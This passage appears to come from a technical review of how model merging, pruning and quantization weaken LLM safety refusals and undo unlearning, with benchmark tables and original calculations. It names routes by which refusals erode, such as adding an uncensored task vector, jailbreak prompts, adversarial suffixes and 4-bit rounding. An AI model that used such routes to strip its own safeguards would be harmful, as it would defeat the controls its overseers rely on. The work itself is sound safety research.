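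Three studies merged the same source models with both TIES and Task Arithmetic. Ma, Shi and colleagues cover case A, *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers case B, and *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (Tung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers case C. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between each TIES or DARE result and the matching Task Arithmetic result. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

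| Case | Study | Merges per method | TIES compared with Task Arithmetic | DARE compared with Task Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ma, Shi and colleagues | 30 | 0.1 less safe | No difference (DARE-TIES) |
| B | Ma, Liu and colleagues | 7 | 6.1 less safe on HarmBench, 8.2 on SORRY-Bench | Not tested |
| C | Tung and colleagues | 3 | 5.6 safer | 4.6 safer |

### Case A: a chat model with one added skill

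Ma, Shi and colleagues added their mathematics and uncensored vectors, one at a time, to each of their three chat models. They used four merging methods and five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0, for a total of 120 merges. Each merged model responded to 400 HarmBench requests. The table gives the attack success rates at λ = 1, where Task Arithmetic reproduces the fine-tuned model.

| Chat model and added vector | Before merging | Task Arithmetic | Linear | TIES | DARE-TIES |
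|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 19.5% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | 19.5% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncensored | 17.0% | 53.0% | 55.0% | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 48.3% | 65.2% | 65.0% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B, uncensored | 48.3% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

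The choice of vector and chat model mattered enormously, and the choice of method hardly at all.

With a single task vector, TIES has no sign conflicts to settle and nothing to average, so any difference from Task Arithmetic must come from trimming or from noise. The linear merges give a rough idea of the noise, because with one vector they should be the same calculation as Task Arithmetic:

(1 − λ) · θ_ref + λ · θ_ft = θ_ref + λ · τ

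Even so, the linear and Task Arithmetic results differed by up to 2.6 points. TIES differed from Task Arithmetic by at most 2.3 points, and DARE-TIES by at most 3.2.

As expected in case A, trimming did not remove the chat models' safety training. It did not protect that training either, since the uncensored vector weakened refusals about as much with TIES as with Task Arithmetic.

The strength of this evidence depends on the density, which Ma, Shi and colleagues describe only as a library default. If the default was to keep 20% of the changes, TIES deleted four fifths of the uncensored vector without weakening its effect on refusals, which would be strong evidence that the small changes did little. If the default was to keep everything, TIES and Task Arithmetic were the same calculation, so their agreement is not evidence about trimming.

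The apparent safety gain from adding the mathematics vector to Qwen and Llama was largely a scoring error. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the benchmark's official check compares the answer with the original text. Ma, Shi and colleagues instead used two classifiers, which together marked 21% of the answers to these requests as successful attacks. When they ran the official check on the chat models and their mathematics merges, it flagged no answers.

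They also compared their judges with their own labels on 100 answers. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the labels fairly well, but Llama Guard 3 flagged too many answers. Its attack success rates were 10 to 40 points higher, far more than any difference between merging methods. To limit such errors, they counted an attack as successful only if both classifiers flagged the answer.

### Case B: a chat model merged from a raw reference

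Ma, Liu and colleagues subtracted a raw pre-trained model from each source model, so trimming can affect the weight changes made by safety training. They merged a chat model with a mathematics model, a coding model or both. They were testing a new merging method and ran the older methods as baselines.

The Breadcrumbs baseline is a useful second comparison. It deletes the smallest weight changes and a few of the largest, then adds the vectors without electing signs. The table shows attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer.

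| Source models | HarmBench: Task Arithmetic | HarmBench: TIES | HarmBench: Breadcrumbs | SORRY-Bench: Task Arithmetic | SORRY-Bench: TIES | SORRY-Bench: Breadcrumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat + mathematics | 26.50 | 35.75 | 33.00 | 28.89 | 37.11 | 35.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat + coding | 38.00 | 45.00 | 39.50 | 31.11 | 46.44 | 36.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, all three | 32.00 | 41.25 | 38.25 | 38.44 | 46.44 | 40.44 |
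| Mistral 7B, chat + mathematics | 55.75 | 62.00 | 63.75 | 69.55 | 79.78 | 70.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat + mathematics | 31.75 | 39.50 | 47.25 | 34.67 | 40.00 | 38.22 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat + coding | 37.00 | 37.00 | 37.75 | 35.56 | 43.56 | 40.44 |
| Llama 2 13B, all three | 35.00 | 38.25 | 44.75 | 37.78 | 40.22 | 40.44 |

TIES was less safe than Task Arithmetic in six of the seven merges on HarmBench, with one tie, and in all seven on SORRY-Bench. (The original table labels the tied TIES result as a mathematics merge but gives its coding scores, so the label is probably a mistake.) Breadcrumbs was less safe than Task Arithmetic in all fourteen comparisons.

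The whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods were equally safe, one would come out safer than the other in all seven comparisons about once in 64 tries. But the merges reuse the same few source models, so the comparisons aren't independent, and Ma, Liu and colleagues report a single result for each merge. The HarmBench rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which fits a set of 400 requests. With that many requests, the difference between two merges has a standard error of roughly three points, so the 9-point gaps are unlikely to be luck, but the 3-point gap could easily be.

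#### Unsafe source models and broken merges

The specialist models in these merges often complied with more harmful requests than the chat models did. On HarmBench, the Llama 3 chat model complied with 21.50% of requests, the mathematics model with 42.00% and the coding model with 61.25%. Merging the chat and mathematics models with Task Arithmetic produced a compliance rate about a quarter of the way from the chat model's rate to the mathematics model's. Merging them with TIES produced a rate about 70% of the way. TIES may therefore have preserved more of the mathematics model's tendency to comply with harmful requests, which would happen if sign election favoured that model's weight changes.

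That can't be the whole explanation, because some merges complied more often than any of their source models. The Mistral chat model complied with 54.75% of the HarmBench requests and the mathematics model with 46.00%, but their TIES merge complied with 62.00%. The Llama 2 chat and coding models complied with 28.25% and 15.50%, and merging them with either TIES or Task Arithmetic raised compliance to 37.00%. Task Arithmetic doesn't trim, so something other than trimming must have weakened the refusals in the Llama 2 example.

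Broken models also complicate the comparison. A model that can no longer write a coherent answer can't give useful help with a harmful request, so it may look safe. Ma, Liu and colleagues found that some models merged with Model Stock, a method that averages models layer by layer, repeated the instruction template and then gave a confused answer. They marked these models as damaged instead of reporting an attack success rate.

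The same problem may affect the merge of three Llama 3 models, where TIES looks clearly worse than Task Arithmetic, at 41.25% against 32.00%. The Task Arithmetic merge had lost much of its ability, scoring 13.12% on grade-school mathematics and 21.8% on MBPP, a test of short Python programs, while the TIES merge scored 53.01% and 50.20%. The Task Arithmetic merge may look safer partly because it is less capable.

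Merges with similar skill scores allow a fairer comparison. The next table shows three of them. The skill is grade-school mathematics in the first two rows and MBPP in the third.

| Source models | Skill: Task Arithmetic | Skill: TIES | Extra HarmBench compliance with TIES | Extra SORRY-Bench compliance with TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, chat + mathematics | 54.59 | 55.37 | 9.25 points | 8.22 points |
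| Mistral 7B, chat + mathematics | 60.88 | 59.21 | 6.25 points | 10.23 points |
| Llama 2 13B, chat + coding | 33.20 | 33.00 | 0 points | 8.00 points |

TIES was still less safe in five of these six comparisons, so broken merges do not account for the pattern. The methods probably do differ in case B.

#### Trimming, sign election or scaling?

TIES trimmed less in these merges than it does by default, because Ma, Liu and colleagues tried keeping 50, 70 and 90% of the weight changes instead of the usual 20%. Sign conflicts are also more common when more changes are kept.

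The next table shows how strongly each step acts at these densities. The figures are original calculations for a merge of two models, assuming independent, normally distributed entries.

| Density | Squared length that trimming removes | Chat model's surviving changes that meet an opposing change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 10% |
| 50% | 7% | 25% |
| 70% | 1.5% | 35% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 45% |

The ten-entry example showed that trimming can remove refusal even when it removes little squared length, so these figures don't rule out trimming as the cause. But sign election was much more active in these merges than it would be at the default density, so it is at least as plausible a cause.

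The Breadcrumbs results also fit poorly with the idea that safety lies in the smallest changes. With the settings that Ma, Liu and colleagues list, Breadcrumbs keeps 90% of the changes and deletes the largest 1% or 5%, so it deletes at most 9% from the small end. If the changes are normally distributed, the smallest 9% account for less than 0.1% of the squared length of the full vector of changes, while the largest 5% account for about 28%. If deletion made the Breadcrumbs merges less safe, losing the large changes is the more likely reason.

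Differences in scaling could also produce the gap. Ma, Liu and colleagues searched for the scaling factor λ separately for each method, from 0.5 to 1.0, and they publish the search ranges but not the chosen settings. TIES averages changes that Task Arithmetic would add, so a TIES merge at the same λ could end up closer to the raw reference model, which never learned to refuse. This could happen even if trimming and sign election did no harm.

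Merging methods can differ widely in safety even when neither deletes any weight changes. The Llama 3 merge of the chat and coding models complied with 17.25% of HarmBench requests under Model Stock and 38.00% under Task Arithmetic, and the Model Stock merge was also better at coding. With the mathematics model, Model Stock had the higher compliance rate, at 36.00% against 26.50%. These two methods differed by more than TIES and Task Arithmetic did on the same benchmark, so a gap of six or nine points does not by itself show that deletion made a model less safe.

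Ma, Liu and colleagues argue that merged models lose safety because selecting weight changes by size fails to identify the ones that matter for safety, and because changes for different skills conflict when merged. Their baseline results are consistent with both explanations but don't distinguish between them.

### Case C: a separate safety vector

The third comparison uses models that He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) created for *MergeBench*. They fine-tuned five specialists from each of eight Llama and Gemma models, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety. They trained the safety specialists on about 348,000 examples, which included both harmful and harmless requests. These specialists' task vectors are the safety vectors in the merges.

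MergeBench reports that, averaged over the five skills, Task Arithmetic reached 87.2% of the specialists' performance, TIES 84.8% and DARE 83.1%. Because these are averages, a loss of safety could be offset by a gain in mathematics, or the reverse.

Tung and colleagues merged three of the MergeBench sets and published the safety scores separately. Higher scores are better. They combine refusal rates on harmful requests and jailbreaks with XSTest, which also checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

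| Reference model | Linear | Task Arithmetic | TIES | DARE | DARE-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.15 | 41.72 | 43.83 | 44.64 | 43.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.25 | 74.44 | 77.91 | 78.94 | 77.99 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 73.94 | 61.85 | 73.06 | 68.09 | 72.50 |

TIES, DARE and DARE-TIES all scored higher than Task Arithmetic with every reference model. If trimming especially harmed safety vectors, TIES should have scored lower.

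However, Task Arithmetic was a poor control in two of the three sets because its merges had lost many of their skills. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Task Arithmetic scored 27.92 on coding, against 56.12 for TIES and 58.11 for linear averaging. With Gemma, it averaged 35.94 over the five skills, against 46.33 for TIES and 48.40 for linear averaging. Adding five task vectors probably moved the weights too far, a problem that averaging avoids.

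Linear averaging is the better control for those two reference models. TIES was slightly less safe than linear averaging, by 2.3 points on Llama and 0.9 on Gemma, and DARE was less safe by 1.3 points on Llama and 5.9 on Gemma. On Llama-3.2-3B, where Task Arithmetic did keep its skills, TIES was 2.1 points safer than Task Arithmetic and DARE was 2.9 points safer. Tung and colleagues tested safety on 1,456 prompts, so differences of about two points could easily be due to chance. The published DARE scores also come from one of three random draws.

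Damaged merges may explain why Task Arithmetic looked safer than TIES in some of the case B merges and less safe in case C. A model that writes nonsense tends to look safe in case B but would probably look unsafe in case C, where most of the safety score comes from how often the model refuses. Task Arithmetic produced the weaker model in the three-model Llama 3 merge and in the two problematic case C merges.

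Of the three reference models, only Llama-3.2-3B is a raw pre-trained model. The other two had already been through safety training, so their merges combine case A with case C. Llama-3.2-3B is therefore the clearest test of whether trimming harms a separate safety vector. With this model, TIES did slightly better than both Task Arithmetic and linear averaging.

Choudhary and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-1B models merged with TIES refused more attacks than linearly averaged ones in both rounds, though those merged with DARE-TIES did so only in the first round.

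#### Does TIES hurt safety more than other skills?

Tung and colleagues report all five skills, which allows a direct comparison between safety and the other four. The table shows the TIES score minus the linear score, so a negative number means TIES did worse than plain averaging.

| Skill | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B-it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +10.5 | +1.0 | −0.9 | +3.5 |
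| Instruction following | +4.8 | +3.3 | −8.0 | +0.1 |
| Coding | +2.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Multilingual understanding | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Safety | +1.7 | −2.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

Safety has the lowest average, but only by a fraction of a point. On Gemma, TIES reduced instruction following far more than safety, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reduced coding about as much as safety. This evidence is weak because it comes from only three sets of models, but it gives little support to the idea that TIES harms safety in particular.

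Merging in general lowered safety more than most other skills. Across seven merging methods and three reference models, merged models scored on average 16.8 points below the best specialist on safety, compared with 23.0 points on instruction following, 9.5 on coding, 9.1 on mathematics and 2.3 on multilingual understanding. Four of the seven methods delete no weight changes, so a merged model can lose a good deal of its safety training without trimming or random dropping.

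### Did any of these studies vary the density alone?

None of the four studies measured safety while varying only the density of TIES or the drop rate of DARE. Ma, Shi and colleagues varied λ but kept the default density. Ma, Liu and colleagues tried three densities for TIES but published only the result of their search. They also varied the share of weights their own method keeps, but that method selects weights by estimated importance rather than by the size of the change.

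He and colleagues tested densities of 10, 20 and 30% and ten values of λ for both TIES and DARE, which gave 30 settings per method, compared with ten for Task Arithmetic. They chose the settings using validation tasks for all five skills, so the chosen density may have suited mathematics or coding better than safety. Their safety validation data also came from WildJailbreak, one of the two datasets used to train the safety specialists, so it is a weak guide to refusals on unfamiliar requests.

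Separate tuning is a serious problem because λ strongly affects safety. When Ma, Shi and colleagues added the uncensored vector to Qwen with Task Arithmetic, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the attack success rate from 32.5% to 46.0%. That 13.5-point increase is larger than any HarmBench gap between TIES and Task Arithmetic in case B. It comes from a different kind of merge, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a difference in scaling could easily be mistaken for an effect of trimming.

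## Do pruning and quantization harm safety by the same mechanism?

No merging experiment has isolated the effect of deleting small weight changes, but researchers have tested safety after pruning and quantization, which also discard information from weights. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Quantization rounds each weight to a value on a coarse grid so that it can be stored in fewer bits; a 4-bit grid has only 16 values. Developers use both to make models smaller and cheaper to run, and some researchers suspect that both erase safety training because safety training changes the weights so little. This explanation mostly doesn't hold for pruning, because a small weight isn't necessarily one that safety training changed only slightly. It is more plausible for quantization, although rounding usually acts more like DARE than like the trim step of TIES.

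### What each operation ranks or rounds

Magnitude pruning, the simplest kind, ranks a model's full weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. TIES ranks the changes that training made to those weights and trims the smallest. A small safety change on a large weight therefore survives pruning but not trimming. Quantization rounds weights to a grid of values without ranking them, so whether a change survives depends on its size and on where the weight lies between two grid values.

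In this invented example, TIES keeps the largest of three changes, pruning deletes the smallest of three weights, and quantization rounds to the nearest 0.01.

| Weight | Before safety training | After safety training | After trimming | After pruning | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5020 | 0.5030 | 0.5020 | 0.5030 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.2045 | 0.2055 | 0.2045 | 0.2055 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 | 0 | 0.01 |

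Safety training changed weights 1 and 2 by the same amount, +0.001. Trimming deletes both changes and pruning keeps both. Rounding removes the change to weight 1, which rounds to 0.50 with or without it. Rounding makes the change to weight 2 ten times larger, because that weight would have rounded to 0.20 before safety training and now rounds to 0.21. Weight 3 has by far the largest safety change, and only pruning deletes it.

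Pruning is also the harsher operation, as Yu and colleagues found, because it removes a weight's pre-trained value along with the change.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, write that standard pruning methods weaken refusals by removing "lower-magnitude safety weights". *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) similarly describes pruning as clipping small but highly specialized weights. Both accounts hold only if safety depends on small weights. Evidence that safety training makes small changes to weights doesn't establish this, because large weights can also change by small amounts.

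Small changes could still end up mostly on small weights, because bfloat16 rounds away more of the small changes to large weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it would then delete a disproportionate share of the small changes that remain. This is an inference from the number format, not a measurement of any safety update.

### Rounding as a kind of random dropping

A short calculation shows what rounding does to a small change. It is an original calculation, not a published result. Let s be the grid step and d the change that safety training made to a weight w, with |d| smaller than s. Assume that the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, the interval of values that round to the same grid point. The change affects the rounded weight only if it pushes the weight into the next cell, and the chance of that is |d|/s. The rounded weight then moves by a full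 step. Writing Q for rounding,

Q(w + d) − Q(w) = s · sgn(d) with probability |d|/s, and 0 otherwise

The average is exactly d. For d = 0.001 and s = 0.01, the change has a 90% chance of disappearing and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01. DARE with a 90% drop rate does the same to a change of 0.001.

Rounding matches DARE exactly only when all the changes are the same size. DARE uses the same drop rate for every change, while rounding a change d with step size s has an effective drop rate of 1 − |d|/s, which is lower for larger changes. Every change that survives rounding also becomes the same size, one full step. Rounding is therefore closest to DELLA, which also drops small changes more often and enlarges those that survive by a larger factor.

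The earlier ten-entry example had two large changes for instruction following and eight small ones for refusal. With a grid step of 1.65, two of the ten changes survive rounding on average, the same number as with DARE at a drop rate of 80%.

| Outcome | Trimming to 20% | DARE, 80% dropped | Rounding, step of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight refusal changes disappear | Always | 17% of draws | 36% of draws |
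| Both instruction-following changes disappear | Never | 64% of draws | 23% of draws |

Rounding favours the large changes, but refusal keeps its original strength of 1.6 on average.

Quantization also changes the reference model's own weights, which DARE leaves alone. Rounding typically shifts a weight by about 0.29 of a quantization step (s/√12 for step size s). For a step of 0.01, that is 0.0029, nearly three times the size of a safety change of 0.001. A quantized model could therefore lose refusals even if rounding mostly preserved its safety changes, because the rest of the model's computation has also changed.

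The assumption that weights lie anywhere in their cells fails in some common situations:

- **The reference weights may already lie on the grid**, for example because the developer released the model in a low-precision format. A change smaller than half a step then always disappears, and a larger one always survives. Rounding becomes trimming by size with a fixed cut-off.
- **The software may quantize an adapter separately.** *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of LoRA adapters with a step of one seventh of the largest entry in each row. Zero is on that grid, so rounding to the nearest value deletes every entry smaller than a fourteenth of the largest. This brought back material that the adapters had been trained to forget. Merging the adapter into the model before quantizing led to different behaviour.
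- **Training may move the grid.** Software usually sets the step from the largest weight in a group, so a change to that weight alters how all the others round.

Two common quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also use sample texts to decide how to round or rescale weights. Their rounding errors depend on one another across weights, unlike DARE's random draws, which are independent for each weight.

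### When rounding undoes training

The clearest evidence that quantization can undo training comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular material. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles, then quantized those models. With methods that also try to protect the model's other knowledge, the models kept on average 21% of the material they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

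The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the text of the novels. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted text less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats it as a rejected answer. To protect other knowledge, the researchers either continued training the model on material it should retain or kept its predictions close to the original model's.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
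|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, close predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, close predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not given | 13.6 |

The retrained model, which had never learned the novels, did not gain knowledge of them from rounding. GPTQ and AWQ restored knowledge of the news articles about as well as plain rounding did.

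Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning usually runs at a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with the 0.0001 to 0.0003 used to train several well-known models. They argue that most weights therefore round to the same values as before unlearning. In their worked example, the 4-bit step is 25, and only changes larger than 12.5 alter the rounded value. That threshold applies to a weight in the middle of its rounding interval, but a weight near the edge needs a much smaller change. If weights are spread evenly through their intervals, a change of 5 would still alter the rounded value of one weight in five.

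The random-dropping calculation also predicts a large difference between 4 and 8 bits. Suppose each change is 0.00002 and the 4-bit step is 0.01. Each change then has a 0.2% chance of surviving, equivalent to a drop rate of 99.8%. For an output that depends on 900 equal contributions, the relative error is about 74%. An 8-bit grid has steps a sixteenth as large, which raises the survival rate to 3.2% and cuts the error to 18%. For comparison, DARE destroyed all four of Deng and colleagues' mathematics models at a drop rate of 99%, but only one at 95%.

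Random error doesn't fully explain the results. It should strengthen forgetting about as often as weaken it, yet the forgotten material came back with every method that protected other knowledge. Perhaps forgetting depends on a precise combination of small changes, which the rounding errors in the rest of the model disrupt.

If the changes are too small to survive rounding, making them larger should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted material. With gradient ascent and close predictions, the match to the novels was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 after 4-bit rounding. With NPO and continued training, it was zero at both precisions. The larger changes had side effects, including a drop from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness for gradient ascent with continued training.

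*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that unlearning through LoRA adapters made models less sensitive to 4-bit quantization. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger updates in a few layers to reduce this sensitivity. It measures success by the share of edited weights that moved at least half a grid step. This measure can mislead if weights are spread evenly between grid points. If every change were a tenth of a step, the measure would be 0%, although about 10% of the changes would survive quantization.

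These experiments measured memory of texts, not refusal, but refusal training, like unlearning, suppresses something the model could do before. Reinforcement learning often uses learning rates as low as those in unlearning, so a short safety run using reinforcement learning might be just as fragile, though this is an inference from how the training works.

### A quantization method that protects small changes

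*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a quantization method designed to preserve small weight changes from fine-tuning. Ordinary methods choose a grid that keeps the weights close to their values before rounding. They ignore the base model, so they treat an error that reverses a fine-tuning change like any other error of the same size. DAQ compares the fine-tuned model with its base and chooses the grid step that best preserves the direction of the changes. One version maximizes the share of changes that keep their sign, and another maximizes the cosine similarity between the changes before and after quantization.

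They tested DAQ on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, after fine-tuning it on a small set of dialogues in a distinctive style. They quantized it to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and rated its style and general ability from 0 to 2. Ranges in the table cover three searches for the best step, all with one step per block of weights.

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | 1.50 |
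| Fine-tuned model | 1.71 | 1.44 |
| Standard FP8 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| FP8 with the smallest rounding error | 0.26–0.52 | 1.53–1.57 |
| DAQ, preserving signs | 1.57–1.72 | 1.38–1.40 |

Standard quantization removed much of the learned style but left general ability intact, which is the pattern people fear for safety training. Searching for the smallest rounding error removed even more of the style, leaving it almost the same as the base model's.

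This may be because DeepSeek published the weights in FP8 and the researchers converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning, so the base weights started on an FP8 grid. A search for the smallest rounding error would tend to find a grid close to the original one, on which small changes round back to the base values. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, the experiment shows the case where rounding most resembles trimming. The result might not carry over to models whose base weights were never on a coarse grid. The researchers also did not test refusals.

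Other quantization methods are aimed at safety itself. They include *Q-resafe* (2025), which repairs quantized models, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025).

### What quantization does to refusals

Direct tests of refusal give much less consistent results than the unlearning experiments. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared versions of six models with up to about seven billion weights. In seven of the eleven 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while measured text quality stayed within two points or improved.

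| Model | Change in refusals, AWQ | Change in refusals, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −61.8 points | −68.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −22.7 points | −20.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | −15.9 points | −12.3 points |
| Phi-2 | Not listed among the seven | −55.5 points |

Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, changed refusal rates by less than three points in all six models, as scored by the study's main AI judge. If rounding harmed safety mainly by erasing small weight changes, Q4_K_M should do nearly as much damage as AWQ and GPTQ, because its grid is only slightly finer. The difference suggests that the damage depends on how each method rounds as well as how many bits it uses.

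Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models and found that neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true of quantized models in general, so it doesn't explain why only some of them lost refusals. The study has a single author and used AI judges instead of human ones, although a second judge agreed with the main one on about 90% of answers. The largest changes in refusal were somewhat smaller by the main judge's count, at 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ.

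Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit versions in two settings and found effects in both directions. In one setting, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the whole reply.

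| Model | Change in compliance when Kaya started the reply | Change in compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point changes were statistically significant. Based on Kaya's own labels, the first change was +19.4 points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks after quantization, down from 45.0%. But it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at judging harm. No 8-bit version changed significantly in either setting.

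The two studies report different results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ both cut its refusals by more than 20 points. Kaya found no significant change under AWQ and a 5.2-point drop in compliance under GPTQ. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because Kadadekar's refusal test used plain harmful requests while Kaya used jailbreaks. Still, knowing only the quantization method tells you little about how safe a particular quantized model is.

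Kaya also tested whether any error as large as the rounding error would have the same effect. For each of the two models with a significant shift, Kaya reversed the sign of the rounding error in every weight, then made six random errors of the same size by shuffling the real error or replacing it with noise.

| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliance when Kaya started the reply | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
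|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Reversed rounding error | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

Evidently, not every error of this size makes refusal collapse in these models. Individual random errors still shifted the Llama model's compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, so the average is a poor guide to any single draw, as with DARE.

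The Qwen result fits the idea that rounding erased part of the safety update. If it did, the rounding error should raise compliance, the reversed error should lower it, and random errors should have little effect on average. But the Llama results have the opposite signs, so erasure can't explain them. None of Kaya's controls used the models' pre-trained weights, so the experiment can't measure how much of each rounding error undid safety training.

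The size of the error also mattered. At half the real rounding error, the Llama model's jailbreak compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. The probability the model gave to ordinary replies had hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the shift.

### What pruning does to refusals

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set half the weights to zero in two Llama chat models. They used magnitude pruning and Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its inputs. Wanda needs sample texts to measure the inputs, and they tried ordinary instructions and refusals. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests. An adversarial suffix is a string of text added to the end of a request to get past the model's refusals.

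| Model and pruning method | Plain requests | With an adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unpruned | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, unpruned | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with refusals | 1% | 4% |

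Magnitude pruning sharply raised the attack success rate but also damaged the model's other abilities. The pruned Llama 2 model averaged about 54% on five general tests, compared with 61% after pruning by Wanda with ordinary instructions. Llama 3 lost so much ability under magnitude pruning that Chhabra and Khalili left it out. They counted an attack as successful if the reply had no typical refusal phrase, so some of the 60% counted as successes may be muddled text. Wanda barely changed the response to plain requests, even though it deleted just as many weights.

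They explain the damage through the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. After pruning, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was between 0.34 and 0.90. After quantization with LLM.int8() or AWQ, it was at least 0.99. They conclude that quantization is safer because it preserves the direction.

Other results, including some of Chhabra and Khalili's own, don't fit this explanation. Magnitude pruning and Wanda with refusals shifted Llama 2's direction almost equally, to similarities of 0.34 and 0.35 with the original, but attacks with plain requests succeeded 60% of the time after one and 17% after the other. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model where it was measured, including models that had lost most of their refusals. Chhabra and Khalili also published no attack success rates for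 their quantized models. When they strengthened the original direction in one layer of the magnitude-pruned Llama 2 model, attacks with plain requests succeeded only a fifth less often.

Depth pruning removes whole blocks, the repeated layers that make up a language model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four small chat models. The models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29–51% after. The next table gives the share of its original score that each model kept. The safety score combines refusing unsafe prompts with answering harmless ones, and the figures are corrected for what a model would score by chance.

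| Model | Blocks removed | Function calling | Mathematics | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0% | 7% | 43% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 5% | 6% | 33% | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 4% | 2% | 66% | 64% |

Safety declined about as much as instruction following and far less than mathematics or function calling (the ability to operate software tools). Removing a block deletes every change that safety training made there, large or small, along with the pre-trained weights, so the experiment can't show whether small changes matter more than large ones. It does show that a model can lose many refusals even when other abilities decline more than safety.

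A short period of retraining on data that included refusals brought the combined safety score, uncorrected for chance, back to between 96 and 104% of the original. However, the combined score can hide a large shift in refusal rates. The original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture without refusal examples, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, but its combined score was almost the same.

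### What a shared mechanism would predict

If all these operations harmed safety by deleting small safety changes, a compressed model should move back toward its behaviour before safety training. It should refuse less in almost every case, and less still when the quantization grid is coarser. Unlearning and DeepSeek's learned style follow this pattern, but refusals don't. Some 4-bit models refused more often than the originals, and others hardly changed.

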